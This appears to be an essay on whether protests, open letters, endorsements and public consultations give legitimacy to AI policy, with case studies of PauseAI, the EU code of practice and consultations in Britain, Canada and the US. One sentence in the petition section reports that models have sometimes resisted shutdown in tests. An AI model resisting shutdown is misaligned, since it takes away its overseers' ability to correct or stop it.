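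This doesn't work for every minority. With the same voting habits, the opponents would need to make up more than a sixth of the electorate. Hill stresses in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review* that politicians stay with an apathetic majority if the minority is too small or doesn't care enough. In 2002 about 400,000 people marched through London, many of them to defend fox hunting, but Parliament banned it two years later.

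Strong feelings also don't always decide votes. Goidel, Davis and Gaddie point out that someone can have fierce views on abortion and still care more about the economy when choosing a candidate. If only a fifth of the 300 opponents chose a candidate based on AI, they would bring that candidate 60 votes, fewer than the 70 the candidate would lose.

The candidates in this example know exactly what everyone wants and how much they want it. *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition* (Hill, 2022) explains that protests and donations become important when candidates don't know this. A candidate who sees someone spend a wet Saturday marching down Whitehall can infer that this person is probably one of the 300.

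Hill's model assumes that candidates know which side each voter is on. With AI they often don't, and they may mistake a loud minority for a majority. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that American state politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and one likely reason was that conservatives contacted them more. Politicians who hear about AI mostly from people who fear it, or mostly from people who sell it, could make the same mistake.

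Hill argues that people are sometimes, though not always, better off overall when a majority loses. To see when, suppose that each of the 700 supporters of fast development would lose one unit of well-being from a slowdown, and that a tenth of them would still vote on the issue. The table varies how much each opponent would gain from the slowdown and how many opponents would vote.

| Opponents who vote on AI | Gain to each opponent | Votes a candidate gains by backing a slowdown, minus votes lost | Total well-being gained, minus well-being lost |
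|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 units | +80 | +800 |
| 50% | 2 units | +80 | −100 |
| 20% | 5 units | −10 | +800 |

Because candidates respond to votes rather than well-being, they back a slowdown that does more harm than good in the second row and reject one that would do a lot of good in the third. A talented organiser could move a country from the third row to the first without changing how much anyone cares, but could also get a bad policy adopted. Hill adds that protests can hurt bystanders, for instance by turning violent, in which case the minority would have to gain even more for the policy to be worthwhile.

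### Whether a big campaign gives a mandate

The claim that mobilisation gives a mandate needs something like these steps:

1. People don't give up time, money or job prospects for a cause unless they care about it.
2. So a big campaign shows that many people care a great deal.
3. Strong preferences should count for more than mild ones.
4. So a big enough campaign has a public mandate for what it demands.

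Activism is usually a sign of sincere concern, especially when people march against extinction. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people have little selfish reason to work for a benefit that everyone will share. A marcher who helps to prevent a catastrophe benefits no more than a neighbour who stayed at home, so the marcher is probably sincere. A company that lobbies against a rule may also be sincere, but it has a financial reason to object either way.

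The second step is shakier. Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady studied thousands of Americans for *Voice and Equality* (1995) and concluded that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked. Only the second reason is about how much they care. Richer Americans were more likely to take part in almost every way, even in protests. Similarly, when Clare Saunders, Brian Doherty and Graeme Hayes surveyed people at the climate group Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests in London, most had a degree.

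Money makes political activity an even less reliable sign of how strongly people feel. A billionaire who gives $10 million to a political committee may be giving up less than a nurse who spends her only free Saturday on a march. Donors can also pay for organisers who get other people to march. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups have had far too little money compared with the rest of the AI safety movement. If a large grant would double the turnout at the next march, turnout partly reflects how much funding the organisers have.

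So far, nobody seems to have paid people to turn out as supporters. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced models, says it has run on about $600,000 since it began in 2023. AI groups spent more than 100 times as much on the 2026 midterms.

People who take part often know their subject. Philip Converse, who found that many people give unstable answers to policy questions, also noticed that some have firm opinions about one topic and few about anything else. He called such a group an issue public. A soybean farmer, for example, may ignore most political news but know a great deal about tariffs. Issue publics tend to be small and narrowly focused. AI probably has several, including illustrators who care about copyright, parents who worry about chatbots and people who live near data centers. Officials can learn a lot from each group about its own subject, but shouldn't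 assume that its members have thought much about other AI issues, such as bioweapons.

The last step fails regardless of the others. A mandate requires a majority that wants a particular policy, and turnout at a march doesn't measure how many people oppose it. Ekō's petition has the same problem, and it accepts signatures from any country. One million people would be about one in 8,000 of the world's population. Signatories ask governments to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships" and to hold AI companies accountable, which supporters of almost any AI law could claim it does. They also sign beneath a misleading statement that some of the most powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, but AI companies generally try to train them not to.

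### Stakes and beliefs

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey offer a more careful reason to give some people extra power. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), they argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much the outcome would affect their interests. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are about equal. This explains why people choose their own jobs without consulting their neighbours, and why a town should have more say than the rest of the country over a data centre on its outskirts.

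The principle has a mathematical justification. Suppose there are two options, and each person's vote is weighted by how much better off they would be under one than under the other. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the total weight on each side equals the total benefit to the people on that side, so the option that does more good overall always wins. In the first row of the table above, the 300 opponents would win by 1,500 to 700.

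But having a stake in something is different from feeling strongly about it. A baby has an enormous stake in whether AI causes a catastrophe but no feelings about it. If AI could kill everyone, everyone has a similar stake in preventing that, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle gives the campaigners about as much power as anybody else.

Campaigners differ from other people mainly in what they believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects to lose 100 times as much as someone who puts it at 0.1%. But they both face the same risk, whatever it is, and at most one of their estimates is right.

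This is an important difference between the marchers and Mr. Smith, who is the best judge of how tired he is. Suppose he wanted to stay in because he had heard that the cinema was on fire. If it is, all four of them should stay in, and if it isn't, his fear gives him no special claim to choose. His friends should ask how he knows, rather than how strongly he feels. Likewise, when a thousand frightened people march to Downing Street, the prime minister has good reason to ask why they are frightened, but has to judge their answer on the evidence.

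People's stakes aren't perfectly equal even when the risk is extinction. A 20-year-old has more years to lose than an 80-year-old, and most of the people who marched in London in November were young, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. But a seriously ill person could die if a slowdown delays a cure.

Stakes differ much more on narrower questions. Illustrators have far more at stake than most people in whether companies may train models on their drawings. It is reasonable to give their views extra weight on copyright, but not on a treaty on superintelligence. Somebody also has to measure the stakes, and almost everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate their own.

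### The London marches

PauseAI has grown quickly from almost nothing. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. On 28 February 2026, organisers counted more than 300 people marching past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI.

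On 21 November PauseAI marched again, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, to ask for stricter rules. CiudadCCS put the turnout at about 1,000, but *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, mentions only "hundreds". On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug led the March Against the Machines along the same route. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* had advertised "a major national demonstration" and offered pay-what-you-can bus seats. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports hundreds of marchers there.

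These are small numbers for London, though not for a movement that had two protesters three years earlier. *one year of pauseai uk*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, includes a scenario in which PauseAI's protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a global pause. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years, and the prime minister might still not agree. Police estimated that at least 750,000 people marched in London against invading Iraq in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

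Sign-ups have grown much faster than marches. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days in September, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than one in 20 of them can have marched in November, even if every marcher had signed up in September. Many of the others may care a lot but live too far away or work on Saturdays. But filling in a form takes a minute, and an official can't tell from the total how many people would do anything more.

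Audience figures are even weaker evidence. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge supporting a global slowdown, advertises the backing of online creators with more than 300 million subscribers. People subscribed to those channels to watch science experiments and comedy, and one person may subscribe to several. The signatures are more useful because the organisers ask for a postcode so that they can send each one to the signatory's representative, who then at least knows that it came from a voter in the district.

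The marchers also want different things, so it isn't fair to count all of them as supporters of a pause. PauseAI wants a treaty to stop the training of the most advanced models. Pull The Plug complains about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and wants more regulation and democratic oversight. In *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report for Telugu readers in India, Kumar (2026) says the December marchers were worried about jobs and inequality.

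Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, thinks this variety is a strength. He told the February marchers that when so many people with different perspectives say the same thing, "maybe it’s time to listen" (quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). He is partly right, because an artist, a trade unionist and a machine learning researcher who independently conclude that AI is moving too fast are less likely to share a single mistake than three researchers from the same office. But they may agree only on the slogan. The artist might be satisfied if companies paid for training data, but that would leave the researcher just as worried.

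### The letter from AI company employees

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the danger that AI will speed up its own development. Its signatories asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. One version lists 1,171 signatories, and there were 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

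The statement that the AI company employees signed argues only that society "may need the option to buy time", which is a more modest request than many people assume. The headline of a CNN report, republished as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes further than the statement, though several of the employees do call for a slowdown in their personal comments. Someone who thinks AI development should continue at full speed this year could sign the statement in good conscience, as long as they want society to be able to slow it down if necessary.

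Signing was also less brave than it might seem. Engineers who publicly contradict their employer risk their careers, which is why people take whistleblowers seriously. But Anthropic's chief executive signed this letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and ABC7 Los Angeles reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. A junior employee at either company may have found it more awkward to refuse than to sign. Signing was probably a little riskier at Meta, which declined to comment.

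The letter is better evidence about AI than about public opinion. The signatories can see how quickly their own tools are improving, and most would have an obvious financial reason to play down the danger. An official should pay attention for those reasons, which would be almost as strong if there were 200 signatories. The signatories certainly don't represent the public, and they don't represent their colleagues either, because nobody knows how many of those who didn't sign disagreed, never saw the letter or were away.

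### Whether unions and churches speak for their members

Some endorsements come from organisations with far more members than PauseAI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the backing of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, along with conservative and progressive groups that rarely agree. An endorsement doesn't show whether an organisation asked its members, so the teachers' union's roughly 1.8 million members shouldn't all be counted as supporters.

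Unions have a better claim to speak for their members than most groups do. Members choose the leaders, directly or through delegates, and can replace them. They joined so that the union would speak for them about their work, which AI affects. Sometimes they have also voted on how AI is used. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA's members approved a contract that limited how studios could use digital copies of actors, with 78% in favour on a turnout of 38%. The union therefore has something close to a mandate from actors when it talks about digital copies. The vote didn't cover superintelligence, and an actor who wants to be paid for a digital double may have no opinion on superintelligence or may welcome it.

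Religious bodies usually have a weaker claim to speak for their members. Few people choose a church for its technology policy, and in many churches members don't elect the clergy. The Congress of Christian Leaders, as its name suggests, brings together leaders rather than congregations. A minister may still speak wisely about human dignity, and many members will listen, but their respect for the minister's moral authority doesn't mean that every member supports the minister's position. A church or union that wanted to claim more could poll its members on the specific text and publish the result, including how many had no opinion.

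Long lists of organisations also make a coalition look bigger than it is. The Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen both endorsed the Declaration, and both also signed a joint statement on AI published by the Economic Policy Institute, alongside unions for service and communications workers. PauseAI and Ekō endorsed the Declaration too, and they run their own campaigns. A legislator who receives the Declaration, the joint statement and Ekō's petition, and sees PauseAI's march on the news, may be hearing from many of the same people four times.

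### What the rest of the public wants

Whether a committed minority is helping the public or overriding it depends on what everybody else wants.

Campaigners sometimes press for something that most people already favour, though not strongly. Compulsory safety standards seem to be an example in the United States, where Quinnipiac found 86% support for them. The intense minority is the part of the industry that objects. By Hill's logic, officials may side with those companies, because few of the 86% will change their vote over the issue and the companies will certainly remember it. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its arguments but told it she couldn't act without public support. When campaigners make it safe for politicians like her to do what most voters want, they make the system more democratic.

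To show that they are in this position, campaigners need polls that name the policy and its drawbacks, let people say they have no opinion, and produce similar answers when repeated a few months later. The London campaigners would also need British polls, since Andy Burnham can't learn much about his own voters from what Americans want.

Other campaigns try to override a majority. Campaigns for a complete halt to frontier AI might be an example, since more of Quinnipiac's respondents chose slowing down than stopping, but other polls have found majorities for a pause. The evidence is clearer for Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation when most Americans say they want more regulation. Pollsters could help settle which campaigns are trying to override a majority by making people choose between a halt, a slowdown and carrying on, and then asking how strongly they feel.

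Strong feeling alone doesn't justify overriding a majority. Campaigners for a halt have two decent arguments beyond it. They can argue that most people would agree with them after hearing the evidence, which can be tested. Or they can argue that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on other people for the sake of growth or convenience, however many voters approve. Constitutions protect individuals from majorities for similar reasons. This second argument is strong if the risk is real, but people waiting for a cure can object that a halt would put their lives at risk too.

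On many questions, most people have no view. Willison recounts that 235 companies signed another letter four days before the employees' letter, defending freely downloadable models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Most voters have probably never heard of distillation, or of tools for pacing automated AI research. A high share of "don't know" answers would be good evidence that they have no view on these subjects, as would majorities that flip when a pollster changes a few words.

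In such cases the signatories of neither letter are overriding a majority, because there isn't one, but both groups are asking for things that could affect everybody. An official who hears only from them will mostly be choosing between parts of the same industry. OpenAI is on both sides, since its chief scientist signed the employees' letter and the company later signed the other one.

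## Public consultations and multistakeholder rulemaking

Governments that want to hear from more than the people who organise letters and marches usually hold a public consultation. Three consultations on AI, in the United States, Canada and Britain, drew more than 30,000 replies in less than a year. Officials can also bring companies, campaigners and academics together to help write the rules, as the European Union did for the most capable AI models.

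### How the two procedures work

A full consultation has six steps:

1. Officials publish a draft policy or a list of questions.
2. They invite anyone to reply by a deadline, usually a few weeks away.
3. People, companies and campaign groups send in submissions.
4. Officials sort the submissions and publish a summary.
5. A minister or agency decides.
6. The government publishes its reasons, including why it rejected the main objections.

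Governments often skip the reasons, which are the hardest part to write.

In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society groups, academics and officials represent organised interests and help to shape the text, often over several rounds, instead of just reacting to it as they would in a consultation. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together a similar mix of participants. Anyone can usually reply to a consultation, but the organisers of a multistakeholder process decide who takes part and how much time each group gets with the drafters.

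Suppose an agency proposes that anyone who releases an AI model must first pay for an outside audit. A university lab replies that the rule would stop it from publishing small research models, which the agency hadn't thought of. The agency learns something useful, and the lab gets a hearing. If the agency then has to explain why it is keeping the rule, the lab also gets the kind of justification that deliberative theorists ask for. If the agency publishes every submission, a journalist can compare what the biggest AI company asked for with what it got. This makes it easier to spot capture, which is when regulators serve the industry they are supposed to regulate.

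Public consultations and multistakeholder rulemaking mostly improve throughput legitimacy. They don't provide equal representation, because participants either volunteer or are chosen by the organisers. They don't provide consent either. A parent who writes in to object to chatbots in schools hasn't agreed to the policy that follows, and neither have parents who never heard about the consultation.

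### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The AI Act, which the European Parliament approved by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks but leaves most of the details to the code. Neither the Parliament nor the national governments originally proposed a code. Negotiators added it in closed talks, apparently because France, Germany and Italy had asked for "mandatory self-regulation".

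The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen experts to write the code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe from AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Bengio therefore helped to draft European rules without being elected. But he did so openly, at the request of a public body legally required to get the code written. That is better authorisation than a foundation can give a fellow in a Senate office.

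About 430 organisations and people answered an initial consultation on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that participants could comment on each draft at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, from the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of groups that promote democracy, puts civil society's share of the participants at 11% and industry's at nearly half.

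| Version | Published | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with new commitments and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents and 18 commitments; some risks moved to a voluntary appendix |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

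The drafters had only five weeks between the first two versions of the code. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) presents the second version as based on feedback on the first, and the text did change a lot. But a campaign group with one AI specialist would have struggled to read 66 pages, work out what had changed and reply within two weeks. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some people who praised the process as inclusive thought it was so fast and technical that it kept others out.

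The third draft caused the biggest dispute with civil society. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected that the drafters had made it voluntary to address risks to fundamental rights, including the use of models to make child sexual abuse material. The groups seem to have got part of what they wanted. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the AI Act through Parliament, as saying that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that the companies had won "important concessions". EPD welcomed the final code's references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but found them too vague to help much in protecting elections.

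### What access the companies had

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting. According to Kroet, they found that model providers, including 15 American companies, had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Other participants in the larger workshops were mostly limited to upvoting questions and comments with emojis on an online platform.

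A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second claim seems to conflict with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had workshops with the chairs in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, and the timetable included a fourth by March.

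The Commission could have defended the workshops better by pointing out that companies know things about testing their models that nobody else does, and that a rule they can't follow won't protect anyone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act itself gives model providers the leading role in drafting and other stakeholders a supporting one. But that means the criticism applies to the law as well as the workshops. This defence also doesn't explain why campaigners couldn't have had their own workshop to respond to what the companies had said.

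Other participants made similar complaints. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end, when others had the least time to respond. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedures flawed and favourable to industry, and *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, objected to closed-door work with companies. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported that campaigners also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that consultancies helping with the drafting had conflicts of interest. Google, however, told the Commission that the other participants outweighed model developers, according to Corporate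 Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

Hardly any of the 1,000 participants make frontier models, but Google's influence didn't depend on numbers because signing the code is voluntary. CCIA (2024), a paper from a trade association for technology companies, warned early on that providers might not sign unless they found the procedure and content attractive. Suppose that signing saves a company €5 million a year compared with proving compliance with the Act another way. The company will sign if the code's additional safety measures cost it €4 million a year and refuse if they cost €6 million. Civil society groups can't make a comparable threat, because the code works just as well for the Commission without their signatures.

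The Commission can raise that €5 million limit. It can also demand more information from companies that don't sign the code, and it could have imposed its own rules if the code had failed. But it couldn't enforce the Act against these companies until August 2026, more than a year after the code was due, so the threat of enforcement was weaker while the drafters were bargaining. Campaigners who want more influence over voluntary rules may do better to ask for stricter enforcement than for more seats in the drafting process.

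### Whether the EU's rules are technocratic

In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the law professor Martin Ebers argues that the third draft of the code added duties that the AI Act doesn't contain, such as getting an independent assessment of the riskiest models before release. He thinks the drafters' job was to explain the Act, and that elected lawmakers should decide whether to add to it. He doesn't dispute the value of such assessments, which many safety experts support. The final code kept the assessment requirement but made exceptions, for example when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

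Ebers also says that the process had no transparency, parliamentary input or oversight by member states, which is too strong. The Commission published the drafts, and its timetable includes a briefing for the AI Board, where the member states sit, and an invitation from the Parliament to the chairs. But he is right that hardly any legal rules governed the drafting. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, likewise describes the process as similar to technical standard-setting but less codified.

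Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the code is too weak, and Ebers thought the draft was too strong. Both could be right about the procedure, because unelected people can go beyond the law on outside evaluators and still fall short of it on fundamental rights.

In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) worries that Europe leaves too much of its AI policy to experts. He starts from a Dutch scandal in which tax authorities falsely accused families of benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. A single mother was billed €30,000 and had to rely on food banks. Alrawi argues that the people such systems harm had little part in writing the AI Act, while industry groups had a large one. He wants local forums before countries adopt AI plans, and an independent body to study AI's effects in practice.

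The charge of technocracy fits the instruments under the Act much better than the Act itself, which elected politicians fought over for years and voted on. *From Technocracy to Democracy* (Unver, 2026) examines three of these instruments: technical standards, voluntary codes of conduct for less risky systems, and regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies test products under supervision. It concludes that experts and companies settle questions of value in all three, while ordinary people have little chance to object. Standards matter most, because a company that follows the official ones for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) says that industry dominates the committees that write the standards.

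Unver proposes reserving places on those committees for public interest representatives. That would help only if somebody paid them, because a disability charity, unlike a technology company, usually can't spare an employee for two years of meetings.

### The code in use

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Another code, on labelling AI-generated content, had attracted more than 180 organisations by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

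The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against model providers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports an open letter from three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asking the Commission to enforce the code fully and check the companies' claims for itself. Such checks matter because even a code that looks strict can depend largely on what companies report about themselves.

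The text of the code on the Commission's site was still the July 2025 version, but work on interpreting it has continued. Companies that sign the code join a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply it. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the taskforce discussed measures on safety and copyright (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the code's commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It recommends priorities and a detailed checklist. Voters elected the Parliament that passed the Act, experts interpreted the Act in the code, and other experts have now interpreted the code in a report. Each step is reasonable, but a voter who dislikes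 an item on the checklist is several steps removed from anyone they can vote out.

The AI Act requires companies to keep information on the energy used to develop their models, but the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to fix this. The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole, not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* dates the opening of the Ombudswoman's inquiry to 19 February 2026.

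If the Commission is right about its powers, officials can't correct a single bad clause without threatening to reject the entire code. That comes close to technocracy, because the people with authority are then unlikely ever to refuse the experts' advice. It would be better to let the Commission send individual clauses back to the drafters with reasons.

Civil society groups have one more formal route, the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission. In November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. The non-commercial co-chair is the deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch.

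### Three government consultations

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. The British government had recently begun asking whether AI companies should be allowed to train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. In October 2025 Canada asked for ideas for a new national AI strategy.

| Consultation | Open for | Replies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
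| US AI Action Plan | About 5 weeks | More than 10,000 | A plan with over 90 actions and no replies to objections |
| Canadian AI strategy | 1 month | More than 11,300 | A summary of themes in February 2026 |
| British copyright and AI | 10 weeks | More than 11,500 | The government dropped its preferred option in March 2026 |

Many of the American comments came from artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work. OpenAI and Google asked for the freedom to do so. The plan, released in July 2025, didn't settle the matter, but President Trump said at the launch that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. OpenAI had also asked for relief from state AI laws, and under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. OpenAI's submission may not have made the difference, since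 the administration already disliked regulation. Without written replies from the government, outsiders can't tell which comments officials found persuasive, or whether they read them.

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, called the consultation a 30-day "sprint". The government also appointed a task force of more than two dozen people to advise on the strategy. More than 160 organisations and individuals complained that the sprint was too short and that the task force leaned towards industry, and some of them later started a "People's Consultation". Officials used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to help sort the replies, and all four companies had an interest in the result. There is no evidence that the models distorted anything, but officials could have avoided the doubt by publishing a comparison of the models' sorting with a hand-sorted sample.

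Language models are fairly good at finding common themes in consultation replies. When the British government tried a tool called Consult on about 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials had. But the most useful reply may be unique, such as a letter from an engineer who has noticed that a proposed test doesn't work. A program that groups replies into themes could easily file that letter under "concerns about testing", so someone should read the unusual replies in full.

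In the British consultation, 88% of people who answered the online questionnaire wanted companies to get a licence in every case, and only 3% backed the opt-out system that the government preferred. After a long fight in Parliament and protests by musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John, ministers said in March 2026 that they no longer had a preferred option.

The 88% figure does not measure British opinion. About 2.4 million people work in Britain's creative industries. If one in 250 of them replied, they would account for 9,600 replies, most of the total, even if nobody else in the country had a view. The illustrators and songwriters had a lot at stake, but officials should have given weight to their arguments rather than to how many of them replied. Ministers may have been responding to the campaign in Parliament and the newspapers as much as to the replies.

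### Who replies, and who only seems to

Companies usually submit the most comments when the subject is technical. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined comments on 40 American federal rules. Businesses had sent more than half of the comments and public interest groups about 6%. Agencies also tended to change their rules in the direction business wanted. Some of this may be because business lawyers write better comments, but that is partly because companies can afford better lawyers.

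A company can also be represented more than once. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) found that one in five participants in EU workshops on the rules for big technology platforms had a direct connection to the largest companies, through law firms, trade associations or think tanks. It originally added that most of these links were undisclosed. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network* (Silva, Vranken and Bank) had to correct that claim, because many participants had disclosed their affiliations but the Commission had left most affiliations out of the documents it released. The overlap is still a problem for anyone using participant numbers to measure representation, but the Commission could have prevented the mistake by publishing all the affiliations it had been given.

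Campaign groups respond to business dominance by asking thousands of supporters to send the same letter, but this doesn't seem to work very well. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2022), Steven Balla and colleagues examined more than 1,000 such campaigns aimed at the US Environmental Protection Agency and found little sign that they got the agency to change its rules. Detailed technical comments did better. An agency looking for reasons can find them in the first copy of a letter, and further copies show only that the group can reach many supporters.

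Fake comments are a threat to public consultations. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on whether to repeal its rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and one college student had used made-up names to submit 7.7 million against it.

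Computers can now also write each fake comment differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a language model to send 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the total, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. He told the government and withdrew them. The model he used was primitive by the standards of 2026, so any official who counts replies as votes risks being misled. A fake comment that contains a good argument does much less harm, because the argument is just as good whoever sent it.

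### Consulting after the decision

Critics often say that consultations are for show. The charge is that officials have already decided, so replies can't change anything, and that officials then cite the thousands of replies as if the public had taken part. If so, the consultation would make a policy seem more legitimate than it is.

The American consultation partly fits this description. President Trump had ordered the Action Plan in January 2025 to strengthen American dominance in AI, so by February the public could influence how the government pursued that goal but not whether it should. Officials can limit a consultation this way without being dishonest if they say they are doing so. An elected government can reasonably choose its aims and ask for help with the details, as long as it doesn't later claim that 10,000 people endorsed the aims. The British case fits less well, because ministers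 announced what they wanted, consulted on it and then backed away from it.

Defenders reply that consultation constrains officials who must answer objections. American agencies must respond to significant comments when they make binding rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court paused an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a comment about whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out. In English law, a public body that consults must do so before it has made up its mind and must conscientiously consider the replies.

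It is less clear how much a duty to answer objections changes policy. In 2007 Greenpeace won a ruling from the High Court in London that the government's consultation on nuclear power had been so flawed that its decision to support new reactors was unlawful. The government consulted again and, in January 2008, announced that it supported new reactors. It had better reasons for the second decision, and Greenpeace had a fairer chance to oppose them. But a duty to answer objections can't make officials agree with them, and it shouldn't, because then whoever sent the best-written objection would be making policy.

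The duty also doesn't apply to much of AI policy. The White House's request for ideas wasn't a proposed rule, so nobody could sue over an ignored comment. The Ombudswoman can ask the Commission for its reasons on the EU code, but she can't order it to change anything. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that she is also looking into whether the Commission is open enough about how AI standards are made. Governments could take on the duty voluntarily by publishing the ten or twenty strongest objections, with an answer to each and a note of what changed. Outsiders could then check whether the consultation had any effect, which they can't do from a summary like "many respondents raised concerns".

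### The Edinburgh stakeholder assembly

On 26 March 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought 99 people together for a day to discuss AI policy. They came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The university's *Governing the Future* (2026) calls the event a stakeholder assembly. After hearing from experts, participants talked in pairs and then at thirteen tables. Each table wrote three proposals on cards, and facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked duplicates to show where people agreed.

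This was more thoughtful than an online form. Participants had to listen to people from other lines of work, and the published report included several of their disagreements, such as whether companies should have any access to Scottish health data. But they were invited because of their sectors. Someone from a bank may explain very well how banks use AI without being typical of the bank's customers.

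The university also had much control over the result. At least ten of the thirteen opening speakers worked there. Its staff wrote up the recommendations, which the report describes as "shaped by" the discussions. They included long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university operates, and a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with the university as its partner. According to the report, groups at several tables independently proposed such an assembly, but they had all spent the day at an event designed by a professor of democratic innovation. The proposals may still be good, but a government should treat them as advice from a university that consulted widely, not as the wishes of the Scottish public.

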